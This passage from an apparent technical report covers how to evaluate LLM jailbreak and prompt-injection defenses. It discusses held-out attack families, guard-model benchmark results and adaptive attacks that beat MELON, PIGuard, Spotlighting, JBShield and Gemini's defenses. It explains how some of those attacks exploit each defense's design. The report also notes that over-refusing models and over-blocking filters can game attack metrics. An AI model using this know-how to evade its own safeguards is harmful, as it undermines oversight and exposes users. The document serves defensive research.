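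A fix may even make some unseen attack families more effective. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after safety training on three categories of unfinished prompts, attacks from most of the other categories succeeded more often. Results also depend on the model. Fomin's method detected 99% of one held-out set of injections when he built it on Llama-3.1-8B and none of them when he built it on a small Qwen model.

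### An invented example with eight families

Suppose a developer patches a model against past-tense requests. All the numbers in this example are invented. The success rate of the targeted family falls from 74% to 0%. The developer also tests eight held-out families before and after the patch, and their success rates change by

-10, -2, +1, -4, 0, -6, +3 and -6 percentage points.

The mean change is -3.0 points. The changes have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the standard error of the mean is 4.3 / √8, or about 1.5. For a sample of eight, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors to either side:

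-3.0 ± 2.36 × 1.52, or about -6.6 to +0.6.

The interval includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that the patch transfers to other families, but an average improvement of five or six points would also fit the results. The developer can say that the patch stopped the targeted attack on the requests tested and that its average effect on other families is probably small by comparison.

The developer should check whether the family that fell by ten points is closely related to the past-tense attack, as requests framed as history lessons would be. If so, it belongs with the targeted family. Without it, the mean change is -2.0 points, with an interval from -5.2 to +1.2. The developer should also publish the success rates themselves, because a ten-point fall could mean that attacks now rarely succeed (12% to 2%) or that they still usually do (90% to 80%).

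### Why more prompts can't replace more families

If the developer sent 400 requests in each of the eight held-out families, the 3,200 results are not 3,200 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that chance in the choice of requests adds an error of about 1.6 points to each family's measured change. If the results are treated as independent, averaging over the eight families shrinks this error to about 0.6 points, and the interval becomes -4.1 to -1.9, which would look like clear evidence of transfer.

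But this narrower interval only answers whether the patch lowered the average for these particular eight families. The developer wants to know about families that weren't in the test, and for that the differences between families matter as well. If F is the number of families, then

(standard error)² = (spread between families² + sampling error²) / F.

Testing more requests per family reduces the sampling error but not the spread between families. In the example, the standard deviation of 4.3 points would combine a true spread of about 4.0 with a sampling error of 1.6, since 4.0² + 1.6² is roughly 4.3². Even with unlimited requests in each family, the interval would run from -6.3 to +0.3, which still includes zero. With sixteen families instead of eight, and the same mean and standard deviation, it would run from -5.3 to -0.7 and exclude zero.

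Even that result is slightly too favorable to the patch. The calculation treats the tested families as a random sample of all the attacks the model will face, but nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet.

Repeated training runs don't add families either. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes an evaluation of ten held-out attack sources with five random seeds each, for a total of 50 configurations. The seeds show how much the result depends on chance in the set-up, but the evidence about transfer still comes from only ten sources. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* partly addresses this problem by resampling whole groups of related sessions to estimate its errors, so near-copies don't count as separate evidence. But it does this within each of its seven families and then averages the errors, which leaves out how much the families differ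 from one another.

### Recomputing a 57-point drop

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones created for the study. All nine models compared on both sets did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young considers this consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks.

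These accuracies cover harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two sets mix them in very different proportions. The public set contains 500 harmless prompts and the new set only 10. A guard model that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of more than 30 points without any overfitting.

We can correct for most of this using other figures in the paper. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Ten of the new prompts are harmless and could account for up to ten of those 49, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 29% to 36%. The rest of the 767 must come from the 800 public harmful prompts, so it caught 90% to 91% of those. The table repeats this calculation for all nine models.

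| Guard model | All prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% → 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
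| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The paper's list of sources adds up to 610 harmless prompts instead of the stated 510, but its accuracy figures only fit 510.)

Qwen3Guard's drop remains, as do those of the other two leading models. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap nearly disappears. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public set and the new one, and its higher accuracy on the public set came from letting harmless prompts through. ShieldGemma-9B's 28-point gap shrinks to between zero and nine points.

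Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalize, and he names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best because it has the smallest gap between its scores on the two sets of prompts. But this model caught only about half the harmful prompts in either set, and it wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. A guard model that guessed at random would have no gap, so the size of the gap means little without the two scores.

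### What else could explain the drop

The labels may explain some of Qwen3Guard's still unexplained fall of more than 50 points. One of Young's examples of an attack is a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. His boundary cases, most of which are labeled harmful, include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard model that lets these through is arguably right. Young reports very close agreement on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this only shows that the annotators applied the same standard, which may differ from the one used by the companies that trained the guard models.

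The new prompts are also harder by design. They place the request in a business or research setting and avoid openly harmful words, whereas many public prompts state the harm outright. Young's results for the public collections suggest that difficulty has a large effect on the scores. Taken together, the ten models let through 8% to 24% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, depending on the category, but 46% of a collection of jailbreaks that users shared in 2022 and 2023. Those jailbreaks had been public for longer, so the models should have refused more of them if familiarity were the main influence on the scores. In the five new categories that Young lists, the models let through 74% to 88%.

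Young notes that he may have favored attacks he expected to work, and that the gap can't prove contamination, which is the presence of test prompts in a model's training data. A difference in style or in the abilities the prompts call for could produce the same gap. The new set is small, but its margin of error, about eight points, is too small to explain the gap. Although the result doesn't show whether Alibaba overfitted the model to public benchmarks, it is useful to someone choosing a guard model, because business-framed requests are a realistic threat and Qwen3Guard missed most of the ones in this test.

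### A perfect score followed by a zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger fall in its comparison of injection detectors. It scores them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that are flagged). The detector ProtectAI v2 scored a perfect 1.000 on a set of 50 prompts that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 that the paper describes as unseen by every detector. The paper calls this a complete failure to generalize to attacks published after the detector's release.

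JBB-Behaviors, however, consists of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plain form, with no jailbreaks or injections. ProtectAI v2 is designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model, and a plain harmful request isn't one. Fomin's tests support this reading, since the detector caught 74% of jailbreaks and 0% of plain harmful requests. The JBB-Behaviors test therefore set a different task, and a detector that generalized perfectly within its own task would also score about zero on it. Fomin also found that ProtectAI v2 caught only 8% of injections hidden in emails, tables and tool results, which is much better evidence of a weakness because the detector is meant to catch those.

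The zero also seems inconsistent with the paper's description of it as the best F1 over all possible thresholds. The threshold is the score above which a detector treats a prompt as an attack. On a set that is half harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. No detector's best F1 can be lower than this, so the 0.000 probably comes from a fixed threshold. The team's own detector also looks less impressive, because its F1 of 0.714 on this set is not far above what it would get by flagging every prompt.

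The perfect score is weak evidence as well. A language model wrote the 50 prompts, and the team acknowledges that the model may have reproduced published attacks. Some prompts may therefore overlap with ProtectAI v2's training data, though the paper doesn't identify any that do. The team also used the same 50 prompts to tune its own detector, raising its F1 on them from 0.77 to 0.92 by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. The data used to choose a threshold needs to be separate from the test set, just as training data does.

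### Separating difficulty from overfitting

A model may do worse on new prompts because they are harder for every model or because it fits the old ones too closely. A developer who has made a patch can separate the two by running an unpatched copy on the same held-out prompts. Suppose the patched model gives harmful answers to none of the targeted attacks but to 40% of the prompts from a held-out family. The developer needs the unpatched copy's rate to judge how the patch affected that family. If the unpatched copy also gives harmful answers to 40%, the patch made no difference. If the copy's rate is 60%, the patch helped a good deal, and if it is 25%, the patch made the model more vulnerable.

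A better control is a copy fine-tuned the same way but without the attack examples. It shows how much of the effect comes from the ordinary conversations in the training mix. A developer who suspects that the patch only taught the model to refuse more often can train another copy on the same number of refusals to plain harmful requests. If that copy does as well as the patched model on the held-out families, training on the attack added nothing there.

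The unpatched copy can also help testers choose prompts of similar difficulty. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates a prompt's difficulty from how often a judge finds the model's own answers to it harmful, and uses this to select training data. A tester could apply the same measure to the unpatched copy and pick held-out prompts that succeed about as often as the targeted ones did. The final measurement needs fresh answers, because prompts selected partly by luck will succeed less often the next time, and the tester would wrongly attribute that drop to the patch. *Beyond AUROC* also runs the same requests without the attack, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from the request itself.

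Outsiders who test a finished product have no unpatched copy. The nearest substitute is a model older than the public test, because its developers can't have trained on a test that didn't exist. If older models fall just as far between the public and the new prompts, the new prompts are probably harder. Overfitting would show up as an additional drop in newer models:

additional drop = (newer model's public score - its new score) - (older model's public score - its new score).

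Suppose, again with invented figures, that a newer guard model catches 90% of public attacks and 33% of new ones, while an older one catches 70% and 30%. The newer model drops 57 points and the older one drops 40, so the extra 17 points might be due to overfitting.

Newer models may simply have improved most at the kind of attack in the public test, without their developers having trained on it. The older model also has to catch enough harmful prompts for a drop to show. Young's study includes a community version of Meta's original Llama Guard, which dates from 2023, before JailbreakBench. But it caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall, so its score couldn't have fallen much on any test. The prompts in a public test are also often older than the test, so developers could have collected the jailbreaks of 2022 and 2023 from the internet before anyone put them into a benchmark.

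A tester can avoid some of these problems by writing new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those as well, it wouldn't have memorized the benchmark, and its trouble with Young's prompts would come from their framing or their labels. If it caught far fewer, the public score would be inflated even for the kind of attack the benchmark is supposed to measure.

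## Testing a finished defense with attacks designed against it

A held-out attack family can be entirely new to a defense, but the people who wrote the attacks had never seen the defense. Real attackers can at least see how it responds, and a level 5 test lets testers do the same.

### Why the attacker goes last

In most published tests, the developer builds a defense with known attacks in mind and then reports how many of them still work. After release, the developer has committed to a design, and attackers can look for whatever it misses.

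Write S(d, a) for the success rate of attack a against defense d. A static test measures S(d, a₀), where a₀ is an attack that existed before the defense. An adaptive test looks for

the highest S(d, a) among all attacks a that an attacker can find within budget B.

An adaptive attacker can always reuse the old attack a₀, so the true adaptive rate can't be lower than the static one. If the measured adaptive rate is lower, the search failed to find an attack as strong as a₀. Any measured adaptive rate is a lower bound on the true rate, because a better search might find a stronger attack.

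Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, because a design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it leaks. Security researchers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle. Knowing the design made it easier to beat MELON, a defense for AI agents. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, text planted by an attacker probably caused it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat MELON in 76% of test cases on one model when their attacking system had no information about the second run, and in 95% when it did.

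Researchers had already learned this with image classifiers. Small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defenses seemed to prevent such errors. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some of them only hid useful feedback from the attacking algorithm and left the classifier vulnerable. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated more published defenses by tailoring an attack to each one. Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, recount that such defenses regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks.

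They think developers of language-model defenses have largely forgotten the lesson. Most test their defenses against a fixed list of old prompts, or run a general-purpose attack algorithm with little compute and without adjusting it to the defense. Language models are also harder to test. With images, an algorithm that needs little compute finds attacks more reliably than any person, but with text the algorithms are slow and skilled people often do better.

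### Running the test

1. Freeze the whole defense, including filters, thresholds and system prompts.
2. State what the attackers can see and how much they can spend.
3. Let people who didn't build the defense attack it, and let them change their methods as they learn.
4. Attack an undefended copy with the same effort, and try the old attacks on both.
5. Check successes by hand.
6. Report the attack success rate (ASR) at several budgets, not only the largest.

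If the developer changes the defense in response to the attacks that worked, the new version needs to be tested with new attacks, because the old ones are now known. Software patches have the same problem. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the agents produced a patch that blocked the original exploit but later let a different one through.

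A report on the test should say whether the attackers had full access to the model's parameters, could see its output probabilities, or could see only its answers. It should also say whether they could see a filter's confidence score, since that helps them too. Their budget should be stated in queries, money or hours of work.

The people who built a defense should attack it too, because they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, as Nasr and colleagues point out. But they have less reason to keep going after the first attacks fail, and stopping early can make a weak defense look strong. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack a detector called Data Sentinel, its first attempts all failed and its scores stayed flat. Partway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the model rapidly improved on them until it had a reliable attack.

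Checking attack results by hand matters because an automated attacker optimizes whatever score it is given. In an early version of the attack on StruQ, a defense meant to keep a model on its assigned task, the attacking model repeated a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed only that language models tend to continue repeated text.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

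In an October 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text to separate it from the user's instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a passage optimized to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model against examples of attacks. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and the Protect AI detector are filters. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a hidden check.

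Three of the four kinds of attacker are automated. Each repeatedly proposes attacks, scores how well they worked, and uses the promising ones to propose more. The gradient-based attacker uses the target model's internals to choose which words to change. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose parameters change as it learns which attacks score well. The search attacker leaves its language model unchanged but shows it earlier attempts and their results, for up to 800 queries. The fourth kind is human, with more than 500 people competing online for $20,000 in prizes.

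The researchers tested each defense only with the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against StruQ. The gradient attack, which they used only on RPO, succeeded 96% of the time. For Data Sentinel, they instead measured whether they could switch the model to another task. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

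They tested the other defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions while doing office work. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the benchmark's own fixed attack, then for the search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
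| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

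MetaSecAlign is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injections. That training lowered the static ASR from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive one only from 100% to 96%. (The paper also cites a static figure of 2%, which MetaSecAlign's developers reported.)

Spotlighting's ASR rose even more, from as low as 1% under static attack to above 95% under adaptive attack, but the 1% comes from adding it to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the static attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static results already showed that Spotlighting did very little, with an ASR of 28%, compared with 30% with no defense.

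The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so all seven defenses have a 0% attack success rate (ASR). *AutoDojo* (2026) reports the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which static attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defense. A low static ASR can therefore be due entirely to the underlying model.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits the results for three of the four models. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The choice of 80 cases would not easily produce a gap that large by chance. The gap may still come from random variation in the search, which ran once per case and which the researchers say varies a good deal between runs. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

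PIGuard resisted the attacks best, though they still succeeded in 71% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its resistance probably comes from blocking too much.

### People against automated search

The human attackers and the search had 29 combinations of defense, model and task in common. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

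The 100% success rate combines everyone's efforts, with up to about 500 people trying each combination, whereas the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a single skilled person does.

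The organizers didn't tell participants that a defense might be present, so participants adapted only to what they saw. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that attackers know how the defense works, and attackers with that knowledge might have needed fewer attempts. The competition also tested each defense on a single task, so the results show that the defenses can fail but not how often they would fail across an agent's work.

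The paper's appendix compares the success rate of submissions with and without each of five defenses, each on six models. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, the rate was higher with the defense. The prizes rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working attack kept resubmitting trimmed versions of it, and each success raised the rate. A higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the defense helped attackers. MELON was the only defense that lowered the rate on most models (five of six).

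### Google's tests of Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published its own comparison, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added eight defenses to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and used three automated attack methods to try to make the model leak a user's passport number through a shared calendar event. They optimized the planted text first against the undefended model and then against the defended one. The table gives the most successful method in each case.

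| Defense | How it works | Optimized without the defense | Optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Puts examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text as untrusted | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
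| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Has the model check its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Checks whether the response obeys the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Checks whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attacks did worse than the older ones against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended models gave the search for attacks too little useful feedback, a problem Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers. An attacker would use the older attacks instead, so testing the retrieved-data classifier with only the adaptive attack would have put the attack success rate at 14.8% when it was at least 68.2%.

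Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier stay low in both columns. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want the model to share their private data with someone they trust. The researchers think both defenses probably overfit to this simple setting, in which the attacker needs just one extra action from the model.

They then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. They first tested it with 1,799 prompts containing planted text that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they optimized new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best method succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. The training had included email tools but not calendar tools. They write that without the second test, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

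They report that the training reduced attack success rates by an average of about 47%, but the figure is in percentage points. Much of the reduction comes from Beam Search, a method that adds random-looking tokens to the planted text. Its success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% for email and from 98.6% to zero for the calendar. Without Beam Search, the average reduction is 29 points. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, and in that case the reduction for the calendar is only 5.4 points.

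### How large the gap is elsewhere

Other studies find smaller gaps between static and adaptive results than *The Attacker Moves Second* does, so a defense with a low attack success rate in static tests will not necessarily fail almost every time under adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defenses with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rises from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model and by 11.5 points on a small Llama model. Adaptive attacks succeed up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which are among the defenses that look strongest in the paper's static tests. That is well below the success rate of the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* against the same three defenses.

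The models, the tasks and the strength of the attackers probably all contribute to the difference, so a buyer can't add a standard correction to a published static ASR.

Comparing a defended system with an undefended one is often more informative than the gap. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that one adaptive jailbreak succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with no defense. The guard model Llama Guard 3 made practically no difference, with a success rate of 97.9%, while SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules before answering, lowered the rate to 93.4%.

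### Are these attackers too strong?

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how much computation it takes to break them. Developers sometimes object that nearly any defense will fail if the attacker has unlimited resources. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but they don't count a defense as secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day.

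Their own figures are a better reply, at least for the search attack. When it succeeded, it typically needed few queries, with medians from 13 to 110 across the systems in the table. Defenses raised the number a little. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median went from 13 with no defense to 46 with PIGuard. Google's researchers spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

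But a company can limit the number of queries or suspend suspicious accounts, and neither study attacked a service that does. The search against the filters also had access to their confidence scores, which an outsider might never see. It is still unclear how much longer the same attacks would take against a deployed product.

A second complaint is that the study tested defenses individually, while companies combine them. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. They don't give separate results for combinations of filters, but the MetaSecAlign column of their table covers a specially trained model with an outside defense added. PIGuard let through 61% of attacks on ordinary Llama 3.3 and 64% on MetaSecAlign, so the training gave no added protection here.

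Google's combination of special training and a warning did better. In the calendar scenario, the strongest attack method succeeded 94.6% of the time against the specially trained Gemini 2.5, but only 6.2% of the time when the researchers added the warning. The warning had already held the same method to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it probably accounts for most of the reduction. Layering defenses seems to help when the same attack can't get through all of them, which developers have to test for each combination.

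The benchmarks also differ between defenses because the researchers mostly followed each defense's original evaluation, and they concede that the results are not necessarily comparable. Circuit Breakers' 100% is for harmful requests to a chatbot, while PIGuard's 71% is for planted instructions to an agent, so the lower number is not evidence that PIGuard is the better defense. The defenses in the AgentDojo table share the same tasks and attacker, so comparing them is more reasonable.

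A defense that fails against skilled attackers may still stop people who only copy published attacks, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having for that reason. For example, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. But one skilled attacker can share working attacks with many unskilled ones. Shi and colleagues looked for planted text that works across many users' conversations, and anyone could reuse such text. None of these studies measures how many real attackers adapt their attacks, so they don't show how much harm a filter prevents by stopping those who don't.

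### Defenses the study left out

The twelve defenses don't include designs such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because planted instructions can't change an existing plan, so the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They added that such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. Their conclusion that defenses fail under adaptive attack therefore doesn't extend to these designs.

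No one has shown that defenses outside the model survive adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that their developers still report mostly static results. Some have attacked their own systems, and one follow-up study ran harder tests on two of them, but there is no standard adaptive test by independent attackers. *AutoDojo* offers some early evidence on DRIFT, a system that restricts what an agent may do but also relies on a language model to spot conflicting instructions. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates more than doubled but remained far below those for most of the twelve defenses.

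### A defense that had passed its own adaptive test

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads a model's internal activations. Its developers ran an adaptive test with a version of the GCG suffix search modified to evade it, and reported an attack success rate of 0%. They didn't publish their code or describe the modification in detail. Derya and Sunar (2026) ran another adaptive test of the detector in *Revisiting JBShield*.

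JBShield computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and it flags a prompt only when both are high. An attacker therefore needs to lower only one of the scores. Derya and Sunar searched for suffixes that lowered the harmful-content score and also weakened the model's tendency to refuse. On Llama-3 8B, they report an attack success rate of 53.4%, or 30.7% when JBShield also tries to steer the model back toward refusal.

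These are percentages of the 88 prompts for which the search produced a suffix. Out of all 100 prompts, the attack succeeded on 47, or 27 with the steering. The choice of denominator affects one of the paper's conclusions. The full attack has a higher percentage success rate than a simpler attack that only lowered the harmful-content score, which succeeded on 50% of 94 prompts, but both succeeded on 47 of the original 100.

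Either way, JBShield's original result doesn't hold up. Derya and Sunar also recalibrated the detector with different numbers of examples and ran a new attack on each version, since a changed defense needs a new attack to test it. These attacks succeeded on 38 to 59 of the 100 prompts. The weakness persisted when the thresholds changed, so it seems to lie in the rule that both scores must be high.

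They propose a replacement that compares activations at several layers and positions with those of ordinary prompts. Their strongest attack on it has an ASR of 7%, even with full knowledge of the design. This is better evidence than JBShield's developers gave, because the paper describes the attack in detail, but the developers were again testing their own defense. They tested it on one model, using only suffixes. Most of the searches used all 600 steps allowed, so allowing more might raise the ASR. The detector also missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, an older attack that writes natural-sounding text, and an outsider who knew that would probably start with PAIR.

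### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the search is poor. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a way of training agents against prompt injection, reports an extreme case of poor search. The researchers used an existing adaptive method on their own defense, but for most combinations of model and defense, the method's reward never rose above zero, so it could not distinguish nearly successful attempts from hopeless ones. The researchers write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claim protection only against static attacks.

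A long run of failed attacks is more persuasive evidence that a defense works, but it isn't proof either. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets under nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

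One system generated those attacks by building on its own earlier attempts, and it may have missed an approach that would work. The attacks were therefore not independent random samples of everything an attacker might try. If they had been, the calculation used earlier for the past-tense patch would put the true success rate below about 0.02%. The filter's task was also fairly easy, because the developer knows the secrets in advance and a program can look for them, whereas nobody can list every harmful answer that a chatbot might give.

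A published adaptive attack loses some of its value as a test, because developers can train on what it produces. Google used the same three attack methods to help create training data for Gemini 2.5 and to generate new attacks for the final test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say that they can't quantify the protection against other methods. Beam Search almost stopped working, which may mean that the model now handles strange strings of tokens well, or that it has learned the kind of strings this method tends to produce.

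Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat the attacks they used as targets to defend against. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were all trained on attacks that came partly from optimization, yet they failed against new ones. The researchers expect more robustness from training that keeps optimizing new attacks against the model as it changes, but only against the kinds of attack it includes. A developer who trains on the output of an attack method therefore needs to keep at least one different method out of training for the final test, and preferably bring in testers who have never worked on the defense.

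## How safety tests lose value when developers optimize for them

A benchmark is most informative before anyone has trained against it. Researchers publish an attack, and benchmark maintainers add it to their collection. Developers report their benchmark scores when they release a model, which gives them a reason to improve those scores. Examples of the attack enter their training data, the attack success rate (ASR) falls, and after a few releases nearly every system scores close to zero.

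At that point the benchmark can no longer rank systems reliably. Suppose two models have true attack success rates of 1% and 3%. With 100 prompts each, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the difference itself. A tester would need about 765 prompts per model to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

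Saturation alone doesn't prove overfitting, since scores would also approach zero if models had become much better at refusing harmful requests.

### Training on the test, contamination and selection

Scores can improve more than safety does for several reasons. A developer may deliberately train on the benchmark's prompts or close copies of them. That can be a sensible patch, but the score on those prompts is then only level 1 evidence.

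Contamination can also be accidental. Benchmark prompts appear in papers, code repositories and forum posts, and developers collect such text for pretraining. They can search their data for exact matches, but this will miss paraphrases and translations.

Developers can overfit a defense to a benchmark through selection, even when no test data leaks. Suppose a developer trains several candidate defenses without any test data, scores them on the same benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. That defense scores highest partly because it happens to suit those particular prompts. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer only needs the scores.

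### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In its usual form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In safety testing, the goal is a model that resists attacks in general, and the measure is its score on a particular test.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law arises because every score contains some error. Choosing the guard model with the best score partly selects for luck, so the winner of one round of testing will tend to do worse in the next. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure.

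In the extremal variant, optimization pushes a system into a region where the score and the goal no longer correlate. Among ordinary chatbots, a lower ASR often means better recognition of harmful requests. But a model that refuses every request, including requests for recipes, has the lowest possible ASR without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The causal variant occurs when someone changes the score without changing what it is supposed to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. A developer who blocks the exact suffixes in a benchmark improves the score in much the same way.

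In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. If a hospital announces it will buy the guard model with the lowest attack success rate on a named benchmark, vendors have a reason to tune their products to that benchmark. Attackers who know what the benchmark contains can use attacks it doesn't include.

The harm from optimizing a score depends on the errors in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score as true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak, and choosing higher scores still tends to find better candidates. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, true quality can fall as the score rises among the top candidates. Sampling error in an ASR is roughly normal, so it mostly causes the weak form of the problem. Over-refusal could cause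 the more harmful form, in which quality falls, because a few candidates that refuse nearly everything could take all the top places.

### Picking the best of twenty defenses

Suppose a developer trains 20 defenses that are equally good, each with a true ASR of 20%, and tests each on 100 independent prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

The lowest of 20 normally distributed results falls, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The best defense should therefore score about

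20 - 1.87 × 4 = 12.5%.

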